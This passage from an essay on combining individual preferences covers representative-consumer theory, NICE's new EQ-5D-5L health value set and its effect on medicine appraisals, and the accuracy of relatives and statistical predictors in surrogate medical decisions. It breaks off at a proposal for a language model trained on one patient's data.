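Rosa prefers b, where she gets an extra coffee and the same amount of tea. Theo also prefers b, because his drinks, measured in teas, are worth 14 × 1.05 + 6 = 20.7 in a and 7 × 1.05 + 14 = 21.35 in b.

A representative whose utility is the number of coffees multiplied by the number of teas always spends half her income on each drink. In a, she has 40 dollars and buys 20 of each. In b, she has 56 dollars and buys 14 coffees and 28 teas. Her purchases equal the group's totals in both situations. But her utility is 20 × 20 = 400 in a and 14 × 28 = 392 in b, so she prefers a.

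The total choices can't show that she is wrong. At b's prices, the drinks from a would cost 60 dollars, and at a's prices, the drinks from b would cost 42 dollars. The group couldn't afford either. Neither choice reveals a preference between the two totals, so her ranking of them depends on the shape of the utility function the economist picked. Jerison proves that if the representative had rejected b's total when she could easily have afforded it, at least one member would have had to agree with her.

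This representative matches Rosa and Theo only at two sets of prices, and a different function that fits the same choices could have ranked b higher. Jerison's examples are more worrying because his representative matches the group at all prices and incomes, so no other ranking would fit.

The disagreement in his 1984 example was tiny, since a payment of less than half a per cent of total income would have removed it. In 1997 he constructed an example with a much larger disagreement. When the price of one good doubles, both consumers need 75 per cent more income to be as well off as before, but their representative needs only about 12 per cent more. If the price doubled and all incomes rose by 50 per cent, the representative would prefer the change even though both consumers would be worse off.

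That example requires a rare kind of good, one that people buy more of when its price rises. Jerison shows that for ordinary price changes the disagreement can't be large if each person's share of total income is fixed and people buy more of every good as they get richer. It must also be small if the representative would buy twice as much of everything with twice the income, as in most macroeconomic models.

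### No average attitude to risk

Many economists assume that people have utility functions of the same type, which differ only in a number such as a discount factor. They then give the representative a function of that type instead of deriving one from anyone's purchases. Jackson and Yariv ask when this is legitimate. Their test is whether the representative's utility from the average outcome can equal a weighted average of everyone's utilities.

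For private goods, where each person consumes their own share, a representative consumer can stand for everyone only if each person's utility function has the form V(x; a) = c·x + h(a). Here x is what the person consumes, a is the number that distinguishes her from others, and c is the same for everyone. An extra loaf of bread must therefore be worth as much to someone with a full larder as to someone who is starving. This is because the representative considers only the average. Moving a loaf between two people with equal weights doesn't change the average, so it can't change the sum of their utilities either.

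For common goods, which everyone consumes together, the condition is weaker and requires only that V(x; a) = h(a)f(x) + g(x). The functions f and g have to be the same for everyone, but people can differ in how much weight they put on f. Suppose each resident's utility from a park is a times its beauty, minus an equal share of its cost. If a is 0.2 for one resident and 0.8 for another, a resident whose a is 0.5 represents the two perfectly.

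This doesn't work for attitudes to risk. Economists often assume that a person's relative risk aversion, which measures how much she dislikes risks that are a fixed proportion of the sum involved, is the same for all sums. Suppose two people have values of 0.2 and 0.8 and will both receive the same reward. The first finds a 50 per cent chance of any reward, and otherwise nothing, as good as 42 per cent of that reward for certain, while the second finds it only as good as 3 per cent. The table shows the result of adding their utilities with equal weight, using the formula for combined risk aversion in Jackson and Yariv's paper.

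| Reward | Combined relative risk aversion | Sure sum as good as an even chance of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 7% of the reward |
| 10 | 0.32 | 20% of the reward |
| 100 | 0.24 | 34% of the reward |

A representative of the same type would need the same number in every row of the middle column and the same percentage in every row of the last. With a risk aversion of 0.5, she would always settle for 25 per cent. The combined figure falls because extra money loses value faster for the more cautious person, so the other person's preferences dominate when the sums are large. Patience came to dominate Constantine's household in much the same way. Jackson and Yariv present their earlier theorem about time-inconsistent groups as one case of this wider problem.

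The two people do have a combined utility function, which we have just used, but the theorem shows that it isn't of the same type as theirs. This matters because an economist who measures many people's risk aversion or patience might put the average into a model and treat the result as a typical person. Most standard forms, including constant relative risk aversion and exponential discounting, fail the test.

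### Predicting and judging

Defenders can reply that representative agents are meant to predict what an economy will do, not to judge what would be good for it. Total spending may be predictable even if the invented consumer shares nobody's values. The economist Arthur Lewbel, whom Kirman quotes, called the representative consumer "a purely mathematical result" that "need not have economic content". He also thought economists were unlikely to give it up, because it simplifies their work so much.

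Even for prediction, the method can fail, especially when policy changes. Kirman describes a model of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. A new requirement affects only some investors. One agent can represent the market before the change and a different agent can represent it afterwards, so studying how the first would react gives misleading results.

A representative consumer can also create puzzles. In the United States, total consumption responds less to changes in income than economists expected from a single consumer who plans ahead, and a large technical literature tried to explain why. Richard Clarida built a model in which people plan ahead and differ only in age. Total consumption in his model was about as smooth as in the real data, so the puzzle may have come from treating everyone as one person.

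Economists use representative agents to judge policies. Jackson and Yariv cite work on tax design, for example. In 1987 Lucas calculated that a representative American consumer would give up 42 per cent of her initial consumption to raise its growth from 3 to 6 per cent a year. Jerison checked whether such a strong preference for growth could result from the kind of disagreement he had discovered. In his examples with similar representatives, the compensation that actual consumers needed differed from the representative's by at most 3.4 per cent. He thinks these examples are close to the worst possible, so Lucas's result passes this test.

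But the test is lenient, because it detects only cases where everyone disagrees with the representative. Most policies help some people and hurt others. Suppose two halves of a population start with equal incomes, and a reform raises incomes by 5 per cent in one half and cuts them by 3 per cent in the other. Total income rises by 1 per cent, and the representative's utility reflects only that gain. Whether it justifies the losses depends on how we compare one person's gain with another's loss, and her utility function can't provide that comparison.

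In 1956, Paul Samuelson described a case in which the representative consumer's preferences would carry more weight. Suppose a planner has a social welfare function, which ranks outcomes by how well off each person is, and always redistributes income to maximize that function. Total demand is then the demand of a single consumer who shares the planner's preferences. This representative's preferences take account of distribution, but only because the planner has already decided how much each person's welfare counts.

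In *The consistency of welfare judgements with a representative consumer*, Dow and Werlang (1986) proved more generally that some social welfare function agrees with a representative as long as she never prefers a change that makes everyone worse off. Jerison points out that an actual planner might have a different function. He also shows, in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (2023), that a representative can exist even if the income distribution isn't optimal under any social welfare function, so her existence is no evidence that the distribution is fair.

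Harsanyi's impartial observer has a better claim to speak for a group than the representative consumer does, because she at least considers what each outcome would be like for each person. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, note that most applied welfare analysis uses weighted averages of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and argue that even these averages can overlook important distributional effects.

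### Models with many agents

Kirman wrote in 1992 that the representative agent deserved "a decent burial". Economists have since developed models in which households differ in income, wealth and exposure to risk. A well-known example is a 2018 study of monetary policy by Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante. In standard models with one household, a cut in interest rates works mainly by leading it to spend now instead of later. In their model, many households have little cash and respond more to the jobs and wages that the extra spending creates.

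Such models are now an established part of macroeconomics, but they have supplemented the representative agent more than replaced it. When Jackson and Yariv wrote, single-agent models were still standard, and economists had only fairly recently begun to check which of their results hold when people differ. A model with many households can show who gains and who loses from a policy, but not how much weight each household's gains and losses should get.

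Researchers who study business strategy make a similar simplification when they treat a firm as one actor with one set of goals. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, propose deriving the firm's utility function from its members' preferences and its rule for making decisions. They first convert each member's utility for a project into a probability that she will approve it, then combine these probabilities according to the firm's rule. Finally, they work out the utility function a single decision-maker would need to approve projects with the same probabilities.

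Suppose two managers each have a 50 per cent chance of approving a project. If both must agree, the firm approves it 25 per cent of the time, and if either can approve it alone, 75 per cent. Now suppose a project has a utility of 2 for one manager and −1 for the other. If we convert these utilities to probabilities with the logistic formula, a common choice in statistics, the managers approve the project with probabilities of 88 and 27 per cent.

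| Rule | Chance of approval | Firm's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 24% | −1.2 |
| Either can approve | 91% | 2.3 |

The average of the managers' utilities is 0.5, far from both results. Csaszar and Eklund find that requiring unanimity gives the firm roughly the lowest of its members' utilities for each project, which makes it more averse to risk. Letting any one member approve a project gives the firm roughly the highest, which makes it more willing to take risks.

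The method avoids Arrow's theorem because it describes a rule that a firm actually uses and doesn't look for an ideal one. Csaszar and Eklund also say that it doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, because it combines choices. That is true for predicting the firm's decisions. However, doubling a manager's utilities now makes her more likely to approve projects she likes and reject those she dislikes. The size of her utilities reflects how predictable her choices are, and she can be predictable without having much at stake.

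If the firm changed its rule from unanimity to approval by either manager, its utility for the project would rise from −1.2 to 2.3, even though neither manager had changed their mind. An investor could use the function to forecast which projects the firm will accept, but the managers couldn't use it to choose a rule, because each rule produces a different function.

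## The value set behind British decisions on medicines

Economists can fit a representative consumer to what people buy, but few patients in Britain pay the market price of their medicines. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the public body that advises the health service in England on which medicines to pay for, therefore relies on interviews. Researchers ask a sample of the public what they value and turn the answers into one utility function for health, called a value set, which NICE uses to judge treatments for everyone.

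In 2026 a new value set replaced one based on a 1993 survey. Under the new set, some medicines are better value for money than before and others are much worse, although their effects on patients have not changed.

### From a questionnaire to a cost per year of life

Patients describe their health on a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L. They rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression on five levels, from no problems to extreme problems. Their answers can form 3,125 combinations, or health states, which researchers write as five digits. State 11111 is full health. Someone in state 32442 has moderate problems with walking, slight problems with washing and dressing, severe problems with usual activities, severe pain or discomfort, and slight anxiety or depression. An older version, the EQ-5D-3L, has three levels and 243 states.

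A value set assigns a utility to each health state, with full health at 1 and being dead at 0. Multiplying the utility by the number of years someone spends in the state gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Five years at 0.8 are worth 4 QALYs, the same as four years in full health.

NICE compares a medicine's extra cost with the extra QALYs it provides. Suppose a medicine costs £12,000 more than the existing treatment and raises a patient's utility from 0.5 to 0.7 for two years. The patient gains 0.4 QALYs, so each QALY costs £30,000. NICE's threshold for an acceptable price is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. It introduced this range in 2026, after the government decided to raise the threshold.

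The utilities come from the time trade-off method. An interviewer asks someone to compare living in a health state for ten years and then dying with living a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until the person finds the two equally good. If six years in full health are as good as ten in the state, the state's utility is 6/10, or 0.6. This procedure resembles the one that gave Ana's utility for B, but it varies years of life instead of a probability.

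People consider some health states worse than being dead. For these states, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten years in the bad state and asks people to compare the resulting twenty years with a shorter life in full health. If someone finds the twenty years only as good as four healthy ones, the state's utility v must satisfy 10 + 10v = 4, so v is −0.6. The lowest possible value is −1, from someone who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the ten that follow.

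The calculation assumes that people care equally about early and late years. Suppose a woman multiplies the utility of each year by 0.9 for every year she has to wait for it. Six healthy years are then worth about 4.69 to her, and ten are worth 6.51. If she finds six healthy years as good as ten in the state, a year in the state is worth 4.69/6.51, or 0.72, of a healthy year to her. The interviewer will record 6/10, or 0.6, which makes the state look worse than she thinks it is because it ignores her impatience.

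The method also sets full health at 1 and death at 0 for everybody. This raises the same problem as adding Ana and Ben's utilities after setting each person's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0. A year of healthy life may mean much more to one person than to another, but this scale gives it the same value for both.

### Twelve hundred interviews

This was the second attempt to produce a value set for the new questionnaire. The first, for England, came out in 2018 and used interviews with 996 people. Independent reviewers found that many answers fell on convenient numbers such as 1, 0.5 and 0, and that some people had given worse health states higher values than better ones. NICE declined to use the value set and recommended a new study with stricter checks.

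*UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of that study, and *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) reports the results. Between January and September 2023, interviewers spoke to 1,200 adults in all four UK nations, 1,102 by video and 98 in person. The sample was representative in age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group, and included people with and without health problems.

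Each participant valued ten states from a list of 102, or about 118 answers per state. Participants then saw the ranking their answers implied and marked any answers they would reconsider. The researchers left those answers out.

Letting people judge their own answers seems fairer than letting a researcher decide which ones are irrational. Carla, who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other, would at least have had a chance to notice the conflict. But the researchers dropped the marked answers and didn't replace them, so someone who had second thoughts about a state had less influence on its value than someone who had none.

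Nobody valued the remaining 3,023 states, so the researchers estimated their values with a statistical model that starts at 1 and deducts an amount for each problem, depending on its severity. The design assumes that these deductions add up, so severe pain lowers the value by the same amount whether or not the patient is also depressed. Rowen and colleagues knew of no evidence that such combinations matter, but they could not have estimated the effect from the states they selected.

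The researchers used a random-effects Tobit model. The random effects account for people who give high values, or low ones, to every health state. The Tobit part treats an answer of −1, the lowest possible, as "−1 or lower", which pulls the estimated average below the average of the recorded answers. According to the summary published with the paper, no single model could capture every feature of the data.

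The worst state, with extreme problems on all five dimensions, has a value of −0.567, compared with −0.594 for its equivalent in the old value set. The finished function probably does not match the preferences of any of the 1,200 people. Each person supplied ten numbers, and the remaining values are estimates from the model.

### The effect on medicines

In April, NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) proposed that new evaluations should use the new values and that existing recommendations should stand unless something else about the evidence changed. Lamb's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), an article for the British drug industry's trade association, reports that NICE confirmed the adoption in an interim methods statement on 27 August.

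The two value sets give the worst health state similar values but differ a good deal for states between it and full health, as Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) found in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*.

| | Old value set | New value set |
|---|---|---|
| Levels per dimension | 3 | 5 |
| Health states | 243 | 3,125 |
| Worst value | −0.594 | −0.567 |
| Mean value across states | 0.137 | 0.322 |
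| Median value across states | 0.109 | 0.336 |

The old set's values were low partly because it deducted an extra 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem on at least one dimension. This applied to 211 of the 243 states. The means in the table can't be compared directly because they cover different lists of states. But Biz and colleagues also converted the utilities behind 39 of NICE's past decisions, using a survey in which 50,000 people completed both questionnaires. Almost all the utilities rose, and the lowest rose most.

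To see why this matters, suppose the values of a bad state and a milder one rise from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.5 and 0.8. A year's improvement from the bad state to the milder one used to gain 0.4 QALYs and now gains 0.3. An added year of life in the bad state used to gain 0.3 and now gains 0.5. Raising and compressing the values therefore favours treatments that keep people alive over treatments that make them feel better. The medians for the 39 decisions show this pattern:

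| Medicines | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| For cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| For other conditions, extending life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| For other conditions, not extending life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The last group includes medicines for migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis. NICE accepts that the change could disadvantage people with some chronic and disabling conditions, including multiple sclerosis. It adds that 11 decisions are a small sample and that most of these medicines gained very few QALYs to begin with, so a modest price cut could make up for the loss. Based on confidential price data, it doesn't expect patients to lose much access. Lamb is less confident. The trade association analysed 71 appraisals and found that patients could lose access to some medicines, though its members have an interest in the answer.

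### Have British values changed?

Cooper, an adviser at NICE, writes in *Better data for better decisions* that the new value set reflects what people consider important today. The weights offer some support for this. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary from the Office of Health Economics, a research company, reports that anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for relatively less. Pain is still the greatest concern. People in Britain talk about mental health more openly than they did in 1993, so they may well take it more seriously too.

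But at least three other things changed. The first is who lives in Britain. If older people care more about mobility than younger people do, for example, a change in the age mix would alter the average even if nobody's values had changed. Researchers could check this by reweighting the 1993 answers to match today's population. Any remaining difference would have to come from something other than the characteristics they adjusted for.

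The questionnaire also changed. Its worst level of mobility used to be confinement to bed and is now being unable to walk about. Someone with the same values in both years would probably deduct less for the new description, so the lower weight on mobility may not reflect any change in how people feel about walking.

The method changed too, including the procedure for states worse than death, the quality checks and the statistical model. The rejected English value set suggests how much such changes can matter. It used the same five-level questionnaire and also relied partly on time trade-offs, but its worst value was −0.285, compared with −0.567 in the new set. The populations differ slightly, and some opinions may have changed between the two surveys, but it is hard to believe that people came to see the worst state as so much worse in about a decade. If differences in data and modelling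 can change a value by 0.28, they could also explain much of the difference between 1993 and 2023.

Biz and colleagues compared each old state with the new state closest to it and found many pairs whose order had reversed. A positive affine change, which only stretches or shifts the whole scale, preserves every ranking, so the reversals show that the two functions disagree about which states are worse. But a new questionnaire or model could have caused the reversals as easily as new values.

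The survey of 50,000 people doesn't settle the matter either, because the participants did not value any health states. It can show how someone who ticks "some problems" on one questionnaire would answer the other, which helps to translate between them. NICE also cites research abroad in which newer value sets differed substantially from older ones. One of these studies reused the three-level questionnaire in the Netherlands after twenty years. A study like that rules out the questionnaire as an explanation for the difference, and it would also rule out the method if the researchers repeated the original procedure exactly. Nobody seems to have done this for Britain, so we can say that the official values have changed, but not how much of the change is due to people's preferences changing.

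### Patients or the public

NICE requires that the values come from a representative sample of the public. Patients describe their own health in the questionnaire, but the people in that sample decide how bad it is.

Suppose the public values a condition at 0.4 and the people who have it value it at 0.6. One treatment cures the condition for a year, and another adds a year of life with it. Each treatment costs £15,000.

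| | Public's value: 0.4 | Patients' value: 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A year's cure | 0.6 QALYs, at £25,000 each | 0.4 QALYs, at £37,500 each |
| An added year of life with the condition | 0.4 QALYs, at £37,500 each | 0.6 QALYs, at £25,000 each |

With a limit of £35,000, NICE would pay for the cure if it used the public's value and for the added year if it used the patients' value. A patient group that campaigned for patients' own values would therefore gain if its members needed medicines that prolong life and lose if they needed medicines that relieve symptoms.

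Patients may value their condition more highly than the public does because they have adapted to it. Someone imagining an illness may think mostly about getting it and overlook how she would live once she was used to it. Whether this is a reason to prefer the patients' value depends on what adaptation consists of. A man who loses the use of his legs may become skilled with a wheelchair, so that his life is easier than an outsider would guess. The public has then made a factual mistake that patients can correct. He may also stop caring about hiking and take up chess. He has then changed his values, as Fernando expects to by the time he retires, and the public's lower figure may accurately reflect how people who love hiking would feel about losing it. Or he may have forgotten what full health was like, or begun to compare himself with people who are worse off. His figure would then be higher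 because his comparison had changed, not because his life was better. A time trade-off produces the same number in all of these cases, so it can't show which kind of adaptation has occurred.

Devlin, Shah and Buckingham (2017) explain in *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of ‘Average’ Preferences* that the main argument for using the public's preferences is that members of the public pay for the health service through their taxes and may need any part of it. They are in roughly the position of someone choosing insurance. Most don't yet know which illnesses they will have, so they are also a little like Harsanyi's impartial observer. Patients with one condition have an interest in how it ranks against the others, and few know what the others are like.

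It also seems perverse to give people less treatment because they have worked hard to cope with their condition. If deaf people adapted so well that they valued deafness at 0.95, restoring a person's hearing for a year would gain only 0.05 QALYs.

The case for using patients' valuations rests partly on their knowledge of the condition. A member of the public has to imagine ten unfamiliar health states in a single interview, and her answers may reflect fear more than any settled preference. Respect for patients is another reason. If a condition is valued at 0.4, a year of a patient's life counts for less than half as much as a healthy person's, even if the patient thinks her life is going well, and she can reasonably ask why strangers should set that number.

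A single scale requires one value for the condition, whether the public or patients supply it. Using the public's value for cures and the patients' value for added years would avoid disadvantaging either kind of treatment, but it would count some benefits twice. A treatment that gave someone an added year in full health would gain 0.6 QALYs for the added year and another 0.6 for the cure, making 1.2 QALYs from one healthy year.

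Even if the public is the right group to ask, interviewers may be asking the wrong question. In a time trade-off, people consider what they would want for themselves. OHE contrasts this with asking how the health service should allocate its money. When researchers ask the second question about end-of-life care, many people would rather improve the quality of a patient's remaining time than extend it. The new value set also comes from the public, but it tends to favour extending life. A person can consistently want more time for herself and think that public money should go first to relieving pain. A function built from personal preferences may therefore not match the same people's views about policy.

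NICE already departs from the value set by multiplying the QALYs gained from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7 if the condition is severe enough. It justified this rule partly by evidence of what society prefers, but OHE's research suggests that the current version does not match those preferences well. The rule is an additional judgment about fairness, since a utility function for health states doesn't determine whose QALYs should count for more.

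### The mean and the majority

The people in the sample disagree with one another too. Schneider (2021), in *Social tariffs and democratic choice*, examined the values that 735 people in the 1993 data gave to having extreme pain and no other problems. The mean was 0.24, but 58 per cent of them gave a higher value. A minority who considered the state much worse than death pulled the mean down.

Devlin and colleagues found a similar pattern in answers about state 32442 from a 2016 study with 443 people in the UK. Four round numbers (−1, 0, 0.5 and 1) made up 37 per cent of the answers.

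| State | People | Mean | Median | Most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme pain, no other problems | 735 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 32442 | 443 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1 |

The most common value is a poor summary in both cases. Only 72 people gave the first state its most common value, 1, which means they would not give up any time to avoid the pain, and 90 per cent gave it a lower value. The summaries worth considering are the mean, which researchers nearly always use, and the median, the value given by the person in the middle.

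The choice between the mean and the median can matter even more outside health. Devlin and colleagues cite a 1985 study of how much people would pay for greater safety on the roads. The mean implied that preventing one death was worth £1.43 million, while the median implied £500,000. The researchers worried that using the mean would let a minority with very high values impose their preferences on an unwilling majority.

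Statistics could show which average is correct if every state had a true value and people's answers were imperfect measurements of it, because averaging would cancel out the errors. Schneider thinks a year of extreme pain has no true value, so people who give it 0.9 and −0.5 disagree and neither has made an error. This is probably too strong as a description of the data, since some answers are careless and people sometimes want to change them. But removing the careless answers would still leave people who think differently about pain and death, and more data would not show which of them is right.

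Devlin and colleagues therefore treat the choice of average as a question of principle. Their paper compares arguments rather than reporting an experiment. They suggest borrowing standards from democracy, under which the result should respect the majority's view, give everyone equal weight and exclude as few people as possible. The median does well on the first standard, because no majority would prefer a higher value and none would prefer a lower one. In favour of the mean, they point out that it takes account of how strongly people feel, and that multiplying it by the number of people gives the total. A median could also leave a religious or ethnic group with no effect on the result if strong opinions are concentrated in that group.

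The size of extreme answers depends on the method. Someone who answers −1 might have gone lower if the procedure had allowed it. In experiments with no lower limit, a few participants' values approached minus infinity, which would make a mean useless. So the weight that the mean gives to people with the strongest feelings depends partly on where the researchers set the limit and how their model treats answers at that limit.

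Excluding such people also raises problems. A person who refuses to trade any time may not have understood the task, or may believe that life is sacred and that suffering is part of God's plan. The 1993 study left out 399 people, or 12 per cent, because of missing answers. Schneider objects that they were probably not a random selection. He also thinks that people who take part in these studies should know how officials will use their answers, as voters do.

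The median has a stranger defect. Schneider gives an example with three people and two health states:

| | First state | Second state | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.65 | 0.44 | First state |
| Second person | 0.94 | 0.83 | First state |
| Third person | 0.34 | 0.98 | Second state |
| Median | 0.65 | 0.83 | Second state |

Two of the three people prefer the first state, but the second has the higher median. The medians come from different people, so the gap between them is not the gap between any one person's values for the two states. The mean is also higher for the second state, at 0.75 against 0.64, but that ranking is defensible because the third person's preference is far stronger than the other two people's. The median produces the same ranking without taking strength of preference into account.

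If no average respects the majority, people could vote on treatments instead. Schneider describes a scheme that would use each person's own values to calculate how many QALYs a treatment would gain. A person would count as voting for the treatment if the resulting cost per QALY was below the threshold, and the health service would pay for it if most people voted in favour.

We can apply this to the 735 people who valued extreme pain, using a threshold of £30,000. Suppose one treatment costs £20,000 and removes the pain for a year, and another costs £10,000 and adds a year of life with the pain.

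| | Using the mean (0.24) | Using the median (0.43) | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the pain | £26,300 per QALY: pay | £35,100 per QALY: refuse | Refuse |
| Adding a year of life | £41,700 per QALY: refuse | £23,300 per QALY: pay | Pay |

A person votes to remove the pain only if she values life with it at a third or less, and fewer than half of the sample value it that low. The mean and the majority therefore lead to opposite decisions about both treatments, even though the people, answers and threshold are the same. The median gives the same result as the vote here because only one health state is involved.

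Schneider recognises that voting has drawbacks. It ignores how strongly people feel, so a tiny benefit to a small majority could outweigh a great loss to everyone else, as four toys could outweigh a cure in the kindergarten. Voting on several treatments can produce the cycles behind Arrow's theorem. It would also require everyone's complete set of values, which ten answers per person can't provide. Later work may reduce this last problem. *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (Schneider, Devlin and colleagues, 2024) constructs value functions for individuals as well as for society.

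The mean is hard to justify as a way of adding up people's well-being. A utilitarian would want to know how much each patient gains by that patient's own standards, but NICE values a patient's pain at the public's average, even if that patient would have given it a value of 0.9 or −0.5. Schneider shows that the treatments that gain the most QALYs on the public's values are generally not the ones that gain the most on the patients' own values. He suggests treating a value set as a collective decision about what to count as a health benefit.

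It therefore matters who decides how to combine the answers. Devlin and colleagues think policymakers, not economists, should decide, but they warn that the question is circular, because a society can't agree on a voting system without already having a way to agree. Schneider would include the public. He describes a proposal to show people several possible value sets, built on different ethical principles, and ask which way of combining preferences they prefer. If they disagreed about that too, someone would have to choose how to combine those answers.

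## A relative who answers for an unconscious patient

NICE values a patient's pain at the public's average, even if she would have valued it differently. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors usually try to follow her preferences instead. They ask a surrogate, typically a close relative, what she would have wanted, and use the surrogate's answer in place of hers.

Suppose Irene is unconscious after a stroke. With an operation, she would have a 20 per cent chance of recovering fully and an 80 per cent chance of surviving with severe disabilities. Without it she will die. She left no advance directive, so the doctors ask her son Mark.

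Under the substituted judgment standard, Mark must choose what Irene would have chosen if she could. Under the best interests standard, he would have to choose what is best for her. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, explain that surrogates should turn to the patient's clinical interests only when it is unclear what she would have wanted. The two standards conflict if, for example, Irene refused blood transfusions all her life for religious reasons and now needs one to survive.

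Substituted judgment makes Irene's utility function the standard and treats Mark as a source of information about it. Suppose she would assign 10 to full recovery, 0 to death and −3 to severe disability. The operation then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−3) = −0.4, so she would refuse it. If Mark were the patient, he would assign 2 to severe disability, which gives the operation 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If he decides by his own values, he will consent to an operation his mother would have refused.

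### How often relatives are right

Researchers can't check a surrogate's answer against an unconscious patient's wishes, so they ask competent people which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and separately ask a surrogate to predict their answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, needs a machine to breathe and is unlikely to wake. Both are asked whether the patient would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

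In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

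A Swiss experiment with 64 families, reported in *Surrogate Decision Making* (Frey, Hertwig and Herzog, 2014), had similar results. One randomly chosen member of each family played the patient and considered 24 scenarios, which combined eight states of health with three life-threatening complications. The other members predicted the patient's answers, first alone and then together. The surrogate the patient would have chosen was right 68 per cent of the time, and the one the law would have assigned was right 70 per cent. Family discussions reached 71 per cent and majority votes 72 per cent, but these differences were too small to show that any method was better.

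It is worth comparing these figures with what a stranger could achieve by always giving the commonest answer. Frey and colleagues sorted their scenarios by how many patients wanted treatment, which allows a rough comparison:

| What patients wanted | Relatives' accuracy | Accuracy of the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Over 66% wanted treatment | 85% | Over 66% |
| Over 66% refused treatment | 70% | Over 66% |
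| No clear majority | 60% | 50–66% |

In the last two rows, it isn't clear that knowing the patient gave relatives any advantage over the stranger. William Smucker and colleagues compared the two methods directly in 2000 and found that the most common answer was right 75 per cent of the time and surrogates 74 per cent. The stranger needs a survey to find the most common answer, but doesn't need to know anything about the patient.

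### Answering with one's own wishes

One reason surrogates err is projection, the assumption that the patient wants what they would want themselves. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues measured this in 2001 by asking surrogates for their own wishes as well as their predictions. One of their studies paired students with a parent, and the other paired older outpatients with the surrogates they had chosen. The predictions were closer to the surrogates' own wishes than to the patients'.

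Projection can be reasonable, because family members often want similar things, so Mark's own wishes are some evidence about Irene's. It becomes a mistake if he gives his wishes too much weight or ignores signs that his mother saw disability differently.

Surrogates also tend to err towards treatment. In the Swiss experiment they were more accurate when most patients wanted treatment than when most refused it. Refusals may just be harder to predict, so Frey and colleagues used a statistical method that separates the ability to tell which patients want treatment from a general tendency to answer "treat". Surrogates had that tendency whether they decided alone or through discussion. Majority votes avoided it, but partly because the researchers counted ties as refusals. Counting ties as requests for treatment would have made the votes about seven percentage points less accurate.

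A surrogate may lean towards treatment because death is irreversible, while doctors can often withdraw treatment later. That concern is sensible, but acting on it isn't quite substituted judgment unless the patient shared it. If Mark thinks Irene would probably refuse but consents anyway to be safe, he is adding his own judgment about which mistake would be worse.

### Borrowing a community's answers

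If relatives predict a patient's wishes no better than a survey does, perhaps doctors should use one. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) proposed a "population-based treatment indicator", a computer program that would predict a patient's wishes from those of similar people. The preliminary version applied one rule to everyone. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards.

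The rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4 per cent in the same scenarios. Both figures are higher than the review's 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

Two methods can be equally accurate and still treat minorities differently. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75 per cent of 1,311 adults would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose 100 patients in such a coma have the same mix of wishes, and their relatives are as accurate for patients who wanted to be kept alive as for those who did not.

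| Method | Correct for the 75 who would refuse | Correct for the 25 who would want treatment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 75 | 0 | 75% |
| Relatives | 56 | 19 | 75% |

The rule gives the wrong answer for everyone who disagrees with the majority. If most of those 25 people belong to one religious group, its members would have good reason to object, even if the rule were slightly more accurate overall.

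Rid and Wendler's version, the patient preference predictor, would reduce this problem by using more information about each patient. They would ask a representative sample of the public 110 to 130 questions about their age, health, religion, attitudes to death and experience of medical care, and about their wishes in 10 to 20 scenarios. A statistical model would then estimate how these characteristics relate to people's wishes. Doctors would consult the predictor only when the patient's wishes and her clinical interests were both unclear. However, people who avoid thinking about death might also avoid the survey, and they are the least likely to leave instructions.

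*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three predictors of this kind, based on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing. One used demographic information, another used information that medical records would probably contain, and a third added more detail about personal preferences. All three were better than participants' partners at predicting whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped, and their accuracy reached 70.6 per cent.

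This is the best evidence so far that a predictor can outperform the people closest to a patient, but it covers only one decision. The 70.6 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people wanted resuscitation. If 65 per cent did, for example, answering yes for everyone would have been right 65 per cent of the time.

### A language model of one patient

Some critics object that even a perfect statistical prediction would not respect the patient, because it would come from facts about other people. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposed training a language model further on the patient's own emails, messages, medical records or interview answers. Doctors and relatives could then ask a simulation of Irene about the operation.

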